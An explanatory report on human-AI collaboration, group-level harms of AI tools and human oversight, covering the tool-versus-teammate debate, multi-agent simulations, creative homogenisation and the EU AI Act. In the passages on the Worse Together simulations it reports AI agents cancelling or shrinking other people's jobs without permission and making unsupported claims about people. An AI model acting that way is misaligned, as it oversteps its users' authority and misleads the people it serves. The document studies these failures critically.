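Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on creative work and found AI systems that ranged from passive tools to cooperative partners. Researchers disagree about which of these roles to encourage.

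In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), Xu, Dainoff and colleagues argued that AI could be both an "assistive tool" and a "collaborative teammate". An aircraft's autopilot follows fixed rules, and the pilot has to take over in situations its designers did not plan for. AI can learn, adapt and start actions on its own, so Xu and colleagues thought designers could no longer assume that a person would be giving commands to a passive machine.

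*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* treats a person and an AI as two agents in a joint cognitive system. Each perceives the situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen next. They also keep track of each other. For example, the AI might detect that a driver is tired, while the driver needs to know what the car is about to do. The joint result depends on how well their abilities fit together, so improving either one separately may not help. The person leads and has final authority, since AI can behave in unexpected or biased ways.

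Ben Shneiderman prefers to think of AI as a powerful tool. According to Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, he worries that the idea of AI as a teammate could mislead developers into building systems that people cannot control. The idea can also obscure who is responsible for a mistake. Human teammates can share the blame, but software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. For example, if an employer says that "the team" rejected an applicant, the applicant still does not know who is responsible for the decision.

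Xu and Shneiderman both want people to stay in charge, so much of their dispute is about how calling AI a tool or a colleague will influence designers and users. Each side has some evidence. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who realised that their partner was an AI focused more on the task and delegated more, and friendly or emotional messages were associated with worse ads. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants seemed to trust a chatbot because they thought of it as a person, and one remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". These findings favour treating AI as a tool. But in Riedl and Weidmann's study, the people who collaborated best with AI thought about what information it had, as they would with a colleague.

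Designers can combine the two ideas by measuring the performance of the person and the AI as one system, while treating the AI as a tool when deciding who is responsible. Users can try to anticipate what information a model has without assuming that it shares responsibility for mistakes.

### When the AI does better alone

In the kidney trial, clinicians led and made the final decisions, as both Xu and Shneiderman would want, but their diagnoses were almost 20 points less accurate than GPT-5's. If the same gap appeared with real patients, a hospital would need a reason other than accuracy to involve clinicians in diagnosis.

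One reason is that the AI had help from doctors, who had written up the cases, selected the relevant facts and left out the confusion of a real consultation. Bean and colleagues' results show how much can go wrong when an untrained person has to supply the facts. This is a good argument for having a clinician examine and question the patient, but it doesn't follow that the clinician should also choose the diagnosis, unless the clinician has knowledge that the AI lacks.

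Average accuracy can also hide how serious the errors are. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate overall. But a hospital or employer would have to measure whether people prevent such mistakes, because they might also add some.

Accountability does not require a person to make every decision. A hospital can be accountable for a system that it chose, tested and can switch off, much as it is for its laboratory equipment. If a clinician has to approve diagnoses that she can't assess, the patient has someone to blame, but the diagnoses are no safer.

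The argument for maintaining human skill is strong where people have to notice when the AI fails. Anthropic found that people with a firm understanding of the problem got better results from Claude Code, whether or not they had trained as programmers. Hospitals still need clinicians who can diagnose, but they could practise on cases whose outcome is known. Letting them overrule a more accurate system to stay in practice would expose today's patients to avoidable errors.

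Values are a better reason to keep people involved, because many decisions have no correct answer. GPT-5 may correctly diagnose a patient and even estimate the risks of each treatment, but whether an extra year of life is worth months of dialysis depends on what the patient values. Similarly, an employer has to decide how much to value experience over potential. People should make these choices even if a model could predict what they would choose, though their right to choose doesn't make them more likely to be right about factual questions such as the diagnosis.

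The choice to accept a risk belongs to the person who bears it. A patient who understands that the AI is more accurate may still prefer a doctor's judgement, and she is entitled to accept the extra risk for herself. A recruiter who dislikes the tool can't accept that risk on the applicants' behalf. Some applicants might prefer a human decision with 81% accuracy to an automated one with 84%, because they could explain a gap in their career to a person, while others would prefer the more accurate decision.

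## Can AI help each user and harm the group?

An AI tool can benefit the people who use it and still leave a group worse off. It may harm people who do not use it. Its users may compete for something they share, such as a budget or a clinic's appointments. Or many people may take the same advice and produce much the same work.

A group can be "worse off" because its losses are larger than its gains, or because some members lose and nobody compensates them, even if the group gains overall. Evidence that some people lose is much easier to find than evidence that the group loses overall.

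### Costs for people who do not use the tool

The casino that replaced its bartenders with machines seems a clear case of some people gaining at others' expense, because its cocktail servers were left with slow machines and lower tips. Encore Boston Harbor, which may not be the casino Forlizzi described, planned to use such machines to speed up service. Gamblers there often waited up to an hour for free drinks because eight to ten servers queued for one bartender. According to NBC10 Boston's *Machines Replacing Bartenders to Speed Drinks at Encore Casino*, managers planned to give the servers four places to pour drinks themselves, and hoped to make service up to four times faster. About 40 bartenders would lose their posts, but 30 of them had already accepted other jobs there, many at higher hourly pay.

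However, the casino is an awkward example of harm to non-users. Guszkowski (2023) reported in *In Las Vegas, foodservice workers push back on spread of tech* that servers at the Bellagio in Las Vegas press a button on the machine to fill an order. The servers are therefore users, though they did not choose the machine, and the non-users who lose out are the bartenders. A machine that pours drinks at the push of a button also hardly needs AI. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Forlizzi passed on servers' complaints, and Encore's figures came from an executive who was asking regulators for approval.

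Hotels offer a similar case with more software. In a statement to the US Senate, UNITE HERE (2023), the union that worked with Forlizzi, described programs that tell housekeepers which rooms to clean and in what order. The union asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments. One had 11 rooms on two floors, and the program made her alternate between the floors four times with a cart weighing several hundred pounds. In *Statement to the US Senate*, Forlizzi (2023) said that such systems rank workers' needs below those of customers and managers.

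UNITE HERE chose this example itself, and it bargains with hotels over the software. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) gathered 320 papers for their review, *Charting the Automation of Hospitality*, but found little research on how the technology affects workers in practice. Forlizzi and a UNITE HERE researcher were among the review's co-authors. The union also blames the way managers configure the programs, so a hotel could probably keep most of the benefits and spare housekeepers much of the walking.

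The three cases in Wang and colleagues' paper, from law, education and work, are clearer examples of harm to people outside the conversation. Brian Hood, the mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted criminal, had lawyers, but he would still have had to prove that enough people had seen the statements to cause him serious harm. Wang and colleagues worry more about people with less money, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer asks a chatbot about her and does not check the answer.

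In education, students who use a chatbot can bring suspicion on those who don't. If 20 students in a class of 100 had used AI, OpenAI's unreliable detection tool would flag about five of them and seven of the others. In one survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 89% of students admitted using ChatGPT for homework. If 89 students in the class had used AI, the tool would flag 23 of them and one innocent student. Its accusations would be far more accurate in the second case, but an innocent student's risk of being flagged would be 9% in both. That risk may be higher for non-native English speakers, since early research found that detectors often misclassified their writing.

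In the workplace case, Samsung lifted a ban on ChatGPT in early 2023, then banned it again after finding that three engineers had given it sensitive information. One had entered source code, another wanted help finding defects in equipment, and the third wanted minutes of an internal meeting. The engineers stood to save time, while the company bore the risk that its secrets would end up in a later model's training data.

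Wang and colleagues based these cases on media coverage from March to May 2023 and deliberately stressed negative effects. They also reject the question of whether ChatGPT is good or bad for society overall, because a single total doesn't show who gains and who loses. That is a good reason to count losses separately, but without a total, the cases can't establish a net loss. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and their combined benefits could easily exceed the harm to Hood, though that harm would still be unfair to him.

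Gains are easier to accept when the people who benefit compensate those who lose. In 2018 the Culinary Union, which represents Las Vegas casino workers, negotiated a contract that requires employers to give workers six months' notice of new technology and a say in how it is introduced. Anyone laid off because of the technology receives severance pay and healthcare benefits, so bartenders who lose their jobs to technology that serves gamblers faster are compensated for part of their loss.

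### Users who compete for a shared resource

Users can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of people who needed the same limited resource. In some simulations, a single AI agent, the "coordinator", received everyone's requests. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and normally ran each one 20 times with each arrangement.

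In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, they wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text used to measure AI use) but had 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers each wanted a correction added to shared software before a release deadline, but there was not time to test every correction. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. In the last, personal assistants arranged a group's food order or trip, and one member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

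The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, then for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The separate agents here could send messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Value of corrections released, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
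| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Personal assistants | Group order or booking honours the member's request | About twice as often as separate agents | About half as often as the coordinator |

The coordinator's advantage varied. In the clinic, it made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-terra's success rate (89.9% against 89.6%) when each patient gave all the relevant information in one call. When the information arrived over several calls, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%.

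Greed explains little of this. In the research setting, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, even though some users had their work cancelled by another person's agent.

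Communication did not reliably fix the problem either. In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents did better when they could read shared patient notes but not message each other directly (81.0%, against 69.5% with direct messages). In the personal-assistant setting, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's working memory in only 47 to 67% of runs. The agent often ordered too early. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

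These results show less than the title suggests. The simulations compared personal agents with a shared agent, and no group worked without AI. Researchers whose agents achieved 30% of the best possible result might have achieved less by hand. Paliskara and colleagues also did not test whether a person gains by leaving the shared agent for one of her own. If each person gained by switching, but everyone ended up worse off when all switched, that would be a social dilemma. The simulations show a coordination failure, which is usually easier to fix than a social dilemma.

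The simulations also leave out much that happens in real groups, such as a colleague asking the others who needs the budget most. The researchers used language models to help write the scenarios, designed them to create conflict, and included only three in the software-release setting. Computer logs determined the main scores, but an AI judged whether agents had consent to interfere, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. The simulations are good evidence that current agents can fail in these ways, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office or clinic.

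Agents may also clash because they respond to information in the same way. In another simulation, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents received the same information and had to spread themselves across the available options. Giving each agent a different number in its instructions raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 out of 8 with one model, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this gain, which suggests that the agents needed some way to differ from one another.

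### Work that grows more alike

The same problem can affect people who take advice from the same model. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people were asked to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, while others could request one story idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains were largest for less creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

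The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a program to convert each story into numbers that represent its content, then compared those numbers with the average for the other stories in its group. Access to AI raised similarity by about a tenth of the range found among stories written without it. The researchers liken this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better while readers get a narrower selection. But the raters judged stories one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether readers would give up some quality for more variety.

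Later research mostly confirms that AI's own ideas are less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found this in all five data sets it pooled, though the effect ranged from small to very large. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each human essay added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. These comparisons don't show how similar the work would be after people revised it. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an analysis of 67.9 million scientific papers. Researchers who used AI published more and received more citations, but the range of topics narrowed. This analysis covers real work, but the researchers chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

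Other studies found mixed effects on variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code that competitors submitted before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the code became more alike in syntax, and many more people set the starting value for their random numbers to 42, an arbitrary convention among programmers. Their underlying approaches did not narrow as much. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes an experiment in which stories evolved over many rounds. Networks that mixed people and AI ended up with the most varied stories, while variety fell in networks with only AI.

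How AI affects the variety of a group's work depends largely on how people and the AI divide the tasks. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories became significantly more alike in genre when people merely confirmed the AI's work, but not when they helped develop ideas and outlines. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested several ways of dividing the work on short stories and scientific hypotheses. When the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than when people worked alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, variety was lower on both tasks. Using five models and a range of invented personas, instead of one model, increased variety in most arrangements.

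Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt a tool. They measure it as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*₀ + *x*²*D*₁ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*₀₁

where *D*₀ is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, *D*₁ between two made with it, and *D*₀₁ between one of each. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Variety is 0.5 when nobody uses AI, rises to 0.525 when half of people do, and falls to 0.4 when everyone does. An AI that gives everybody the same unusual idea adds variety while few people use it and removes variety once they all do. A trial with a handful of users could therefore miss the loss completely.

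The participants in this experiment did not choose whether to use AI. Nguyen and colleagues simulated each level of adoption by mixing work from separate groups, so they could not observe people reacting to one another. For example, a novelist who noticed that everyone's plots had become similar might deliberately write a different kind of plot.

Whether convergence matters depends on the task. If ten doctors give the same correct diagnosis because they use the same model, their patients benefit. If the model is wrong, the doctors may all make the same mistake, and a second opinion adds very little. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses this risk as "algorithmic monoculture", a term that also fits the invented case in which one screening tool led three employers to reject the same 27 people. For stories and hypotheses, variety is valuable in its own right, because readers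 differ in taste and scientists don't know in advance which hypothesis is right. Even so, a small rise in similarity may be acceptable if the work is better, as it almost certainly is for a school newsletter.

### Should an agent be loyal only to its user?

One response is that a user's agent should serve the user, and that laws and markets should protect everyone else. People already accept this from lawyers, who argue for one side and leave the judge to weigh both. If other people have loyal agents too, each person has an advocate. A patient could not rely on an agent that might give away her appointment because it thought someone else was sicker. An agent that balanced everyone's interests would also need a weight for each person's interests, and in practice its developer would set those weights.

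*Worse Together* offers this position some support. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's separate agents to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The agents still worked for separate patients but followed a common procedure. The coordinator did not have the extra instructions, so the comparison somewhat favours the separate agents. Still, the result suggests that better rules can solve some group problems without making agents less loyal.

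The argument is weaker where the people harmed have neither an agent nor a realistic way to object. Hood dropped his claim, and the law is often slow to protect affected people. Markets mainly respond to buyers. UNITE HERE points out that outside companies sell housekeeping software to hotels, so the housekeepers' experience counts only if it helps to sell the product. The union has won the right to negotiate over new technology for more than half of its members, but in several cases it had to strike or threaten to strike.

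Even lawyers may not lie to the court for a client. In the personal-assistant setting, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of team runs, according to an AI judge. An agent can avoid inventing facts, cancelling other people's work or robbing a pharmacy like Riedl's robot without deciding whose interests matter most. Users would lose little that they are entitled to under these limits. But the limits would not be enough to protect a bartender's job or a rejected applicant, because an agent's honest and lawful work for someone else can still harm these people.

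### What a single shared agent would cost

If a group chose one agent for everyone, its members would give up some privacy. Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator sees every request, and some of their scenarios involve people who need to eat early because of their medication. A workplace agent may also reveal such details to colleagues. Anthropic's *Why multiplayer AI matters*, a training page for teams, presents it as an advantage that every person and agent in a shared space can see what someone asks the AI to do. That helps a team keep track of decisions, but it could discourage an employee from asking a basic question or mentioning an illness.

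Members who share one agent would also lose some choice, because somebody has to choose its model and instructions for everyone. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) studied 14 teams that used shared AI agents on writing projects for a week. The teams treated the agents' output as common property but regarded the profiles that defined each agent as personal territory. A coordinator that maximises the total value of finished jobs may also drop one person's work entirely, and that person would have no agent of their own to argue for it. Sharing an agent to reduce competition may also make members' work more alike if they all take ideas from the same model.

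Groups can sometimes get the benefits of coordination without handing every request to one agent. In the research setting, Paliskara and colleagues let people keep their own agents and added a lead agent to direct them. This improved results for groups of every size, although letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference in the personal-assistant setting. In the software-release setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, provided they all knew the release manager's order of priority, so someone still had to decide whose correction would wait.

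## Who should oversee an AI system, and for whom?

A manager who decides whose work AI agents do first has power over everyone who has to wait, so someone should be able to check how the manager uses that power. The same applies to an employer that screens applicants with software. Four kinds of overseer can do this, and each can see different things.

In the invented hiring example, the recruiter is the user. She sees individual ratings and can overrule one that looks wrong, but she can't tell that the tool rejects older applicants more often unless someone adds up the results. The employer, which deploys the tool, can add them up. It can also give recruiters more time or stop using the tool, though it has a financial interest in the hours the tool saves. An independent body, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, can check the employer's figures and compare them with other employers'.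 Only this comparison would show that three employers had rejected the same 27 people. The public can decide, through elections, legislation and consultations, whether employers may use such software at all.

Applicants depend on these overseers to look for the errors that harm them. But the recruiter and the employer, who are closest to the tool, are both trying to fill a vacancy.

### Control and automation together

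Engineers have often treated automation and human control as opposites. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces this habit to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 ranked automation on ten levels. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman argues that this single scale led designers to think more automation meant less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and illustrates this with four designs for a device that gives hospital patients pain medication.

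| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. The device blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. (Compare a bicycle or a piano.) | The patient squeezes a trigger, and sensors and machine learning set a safe dose. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices. (Compare a digital camera.) |
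| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount. (Compare a clock or a mousetrap.) | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. (Compare an airbag or a pacemaker.) |

The design with high control and high automation makes sense because the patient knows how much pain they feel, which the sensors can't measure, but needs the machine to calculate a safe dose.

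Shneiderman doesn't recommend this combination for everything. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to play the piano herself. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that depended on a single sensor. The pilots' manual didn't describe the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. But limiting pilots' control can also prevent a deadly mistake, which is why they cannot engage a jet's reverse thrust until a sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

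Shneiderman's framework doesn't specify whose control counts. A patient who squeezes a trigger for pain medication is also the person who feels the pain, but a recruiter who uses a screening tool doesn't bear the consequences of wrongly rejecting an applicant. A tool that let the recruiter adjust every criterion could rank high on both human control and automation while giving applicants no control. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control, so two designers could place the same product in different quadrants of the framework.

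### Faster systems and longer tasks

Most of Shneiderman's examples, such as lifts, thermostats and cameras, do one thing and show the result at once, so a user who dislikes a photograph can take another. Control becomes harder when a system acts faster than people can follow, or runs for so long that they stop paying attention. Shneiderman concedes that people struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that they may lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Xu's overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists similar problems, including operators who are "out of the loop" and no longer aware of the situation.

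AI agents can work quickly and for long periods. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 job applications overnight, taking ten steps for each. A recruiter would need nearly 28 hours to check all 10,000 steps at ten seconds each. She will read a summary instead, and if the agent wrote it, she will be relying on the agent's account of its own work.

People can still control such an agent, but mostly before and after it works. An employer could let it draft rejections but not send them, and could log everything it did. Shneiderman recommends reversible actions and audit trails. He notes that when high-speed trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes, market managers could often repair the damage because they had records of the trades. A wrongly rejected applicant is harder to help once somebody else has the job, so the employer would need to check the log before filling the position.

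Even agents can therefore combine high automation with high control, but much of the control passes from the user to the organisation that sets the limits and keeps the records. For example, a recruiter who can stop an agent at any time still has little control if it finishes the task while she is asleep.

### When does human review catch errors?

Many governments have relied on the person using an algorithm to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests they cannot. Worse, the requirement can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

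Green last revised the paper in October 2022, so its evidence predates today's chatbots. Later studies support part of the argument and help explain what an overseer needs: information, competence, time and authority.

Overseers need information about patterns as well as single cases. Participants in the résumé experiment tended to follow the biased AI, although they could have rejected any recommendation. A shortlist drawn from five résumés reveals very little about bias. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues argue in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and can predict how it processes information. They add that a large amount of information may persuade people that a result is good before they have checked it. A questionnaire about whether an explanation was satisfying rates the system, not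 the overseer's grasp of it.

Competence matters because a reviewer who knows less than the AI can't reliably tell when it is wrong. Such a reviewer can also reject good advice, which accounted for most of the clinicians' mistakes in the kidney trial.

Even a competent reviewer can run out of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comments to the *Financial Times* about human review of automated decisions, such as banning Gmail accounts. Green said that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging such decisions anyway.

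Authority can also be mainly formal, as it was for some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed. A recruiter who has to justify every rating she overrules, but none that she accepts, will probably overrule fewer.

These studies are good evidence that review can fail, but none measured how many errors trained reviewers catch in their ordinary jobs over months, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how well its own reviewers will do.

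To know whether human review reduces errors, an employer would have to measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers correct and how many of its correct decisions they overturn. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 18 new errors and leaves 88. If she overturns 4% of the correct decisions, she adds 36 errors and leaves 106, so the employer would have done better without her if all errors are equally serious.

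Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", would require this kind of evidence before a government agency could use an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that any planned human review has empirical support, then submit its case for democratic public review and approval. This would stop agencies from using a human reviewer as an excuse for a bad system, and let the public reject a system that works as intended but serves a purpose people object to.

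This process has drawbacks, though. Public approval takes time, and evidence gathered before approval may not hold after the vendor updates the software. Green also designed the process for governments, whereas most employers are private. Someone still has to deal with unusual cases that no trial included.

### Loosening review in stages

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot programme that reduces human review in steps. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, Nolla Health began to let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks only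 a weekly sample.

The purpose of review depends on when it happens and how many cases it covers. A physician who has to approve a prescription before it is issued can protect that patient. One who reads it afterwards may still be able to correct it, but the patient might already have started the treatment. Checking a sample of prescriptions is meant to show whether the system as a whole is still working, and does nothing directly for most patients.

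Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. The chance that it makes none is 61% over the first 100 patients and 8% over the first 500. If physicians notice only half of these mistakes, the chance that they find none among the first 500 patients rises to 29%. A clean record over the first two stages would therefore be fairly good evidence against common mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones.

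Physicians then have to rely on sampling to catch mistakes that the early stages missed. If the service grew to 1,000 patients a week and a physician checked 50 of them, a mistake of this kind would turn up in the sample about once every four weeks, and the AI would have made about 20 such mistakes in that time.

This may be a reasonable risk for acne creams, because the choice of drugs is narrow and patients whose skin gets worse will usually notice. The same thresholds would be much harder to defend for a drug whose side effects take years to appear, because reviewing 500 prescriptions would not reveal those effects. They would also be harder to defend in hiring, because applicants seldom learn that a rejection was a mistake.

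The pilot has several overseers. The state approved the experiment, the company runs the system, and physicians check its decisions. This is closer to institutional oversight than relying on one reviewer, but it will work only if bad results can delay the next stage or reverse the last one.

### How EU law divides the work

The phrase "human-centric AI" has appeared in European policy since at least 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines call for AI that serves humanity and the common good. Schmager and colleagues note that the guidelines also give humans a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life.

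Those guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 is law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Under Article 2, the Act applies to affected persons in the EU.

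The Act assigns most duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls deployers "users", but the deployer of a screening tool is normally the employer. The employer may assign oversight to the recruiter, who is the user in the ordinary sense.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for screening job applicants. The dates in the table apply to this software.

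| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep its logs; inform workers and people subject to its decisions | 2 December 2027 |
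| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess before first use whom the system could harm and how, how oversight will work, and what to do if harm occurs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it significantly affects | Formally 2 August 2026 |

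Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover much of what an overseer needs. Article 14, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system while it is in use. Article 26 explicitly mentions competence and authority, but it covers time only if time counts as "support". Neither article obliges an employer to find out how many of the system's errors its recruiters catch. The Act normally requires a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match.

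While the Act was in the final stages of legislation, Calero Valdez and colleagues objected that it left human oversight and related terms underdefined. They feared that implementation would be rushed and confused unless researchers developed ways to measure how well people oversee AI. Asking reviewers to stay aware of overreliance does little to prevent it, because people who follow an explanation without checking it seldom realise they are doing so.

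The fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 comes closest to Green's proposal, because it makes an organisation consider affected persons before it starts using the system. But a private employer that buys screening software usually doesn't have to carry one out. Organisations that are required to do so must identify the groups likely to be affected and notify a regulator of the results. The Act encourages but doesn't require them to consult those groups where appropriate, so an assessment can describe the risks to applicants without input from any applicant.

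Applicants have a more direct claim under Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. Affected persons can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision. That is a sensible test, because Article 86 gives them no right to a new decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data-protection law already contains a similar one.

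### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. High-risk duties for recruitment software and similar systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they made the change because the technical standards and national bodies that companies need in order to comply were late. Members of the Parliament voted for the changes by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

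There was a case for waiting, because developers would have struggled to design for "effective" oversight without standards that specify what it means. But the delay benefits providers and deployers, while applicants go another 16 months without the protections.

Some applicants will wait longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could install a screening tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Public authorities must make such systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

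The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from its original date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the rules that classify recruitment software as high-risk are among those postponed, and Article 111 exempts older systems from the Act's entire high-risk regime. On a literal reading, hardly any applicant could use the right before December 2027, though a court might read the provisions more generously.

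The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train people. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who deal with AI were sufficiently "AI literate". They now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, a duty that is easier to meet with a short online course. Article 26 will still separately require competent overseers once it applies.

Independent oversight became stronger in some respects. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, became solely responsible for supervising AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can enter a company's premises, examine its records, appoint outside experts to help, and order the company to explain its systems. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems,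 including many hiring tools that vendors build on another company's model.

National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documents they need through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the EU AI Act. That authority must obtain missing documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can also complain to the authority, whether or not they have used the system. A rejected job applicant could report an employer, but she would first have to suspect that software played a part in the decision.

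### Does the Act answer its critics?

A year before the EU adopted the Act, Sigfrids and colleagues made three criticisms of how policy papers used "human-centric". Governments had borrowed a design method meant for users without adapting it to citizens. They had largely equated human-centricity with respect for human and fundamental rights, which are necessary but don't amount to human flourishing. They also used the word so ambiguously that officials couldn't tell how to put it into practice.

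The Act partly addresses the complaint about users. It protects people who never touch a system and lets them complain and, in time, demand explanations. Article 2 also lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and allow collective agreements that do so, which leaves room for contracts like the one the Culinary Union negotiated in Las Vegas. But the Act mostly gives people rights to be informed and to object after an organisation has chosen its system. Citizens elect the legislators who write the rules, but the Act gives them no say in whether a particular employer or benefits office should use AI.

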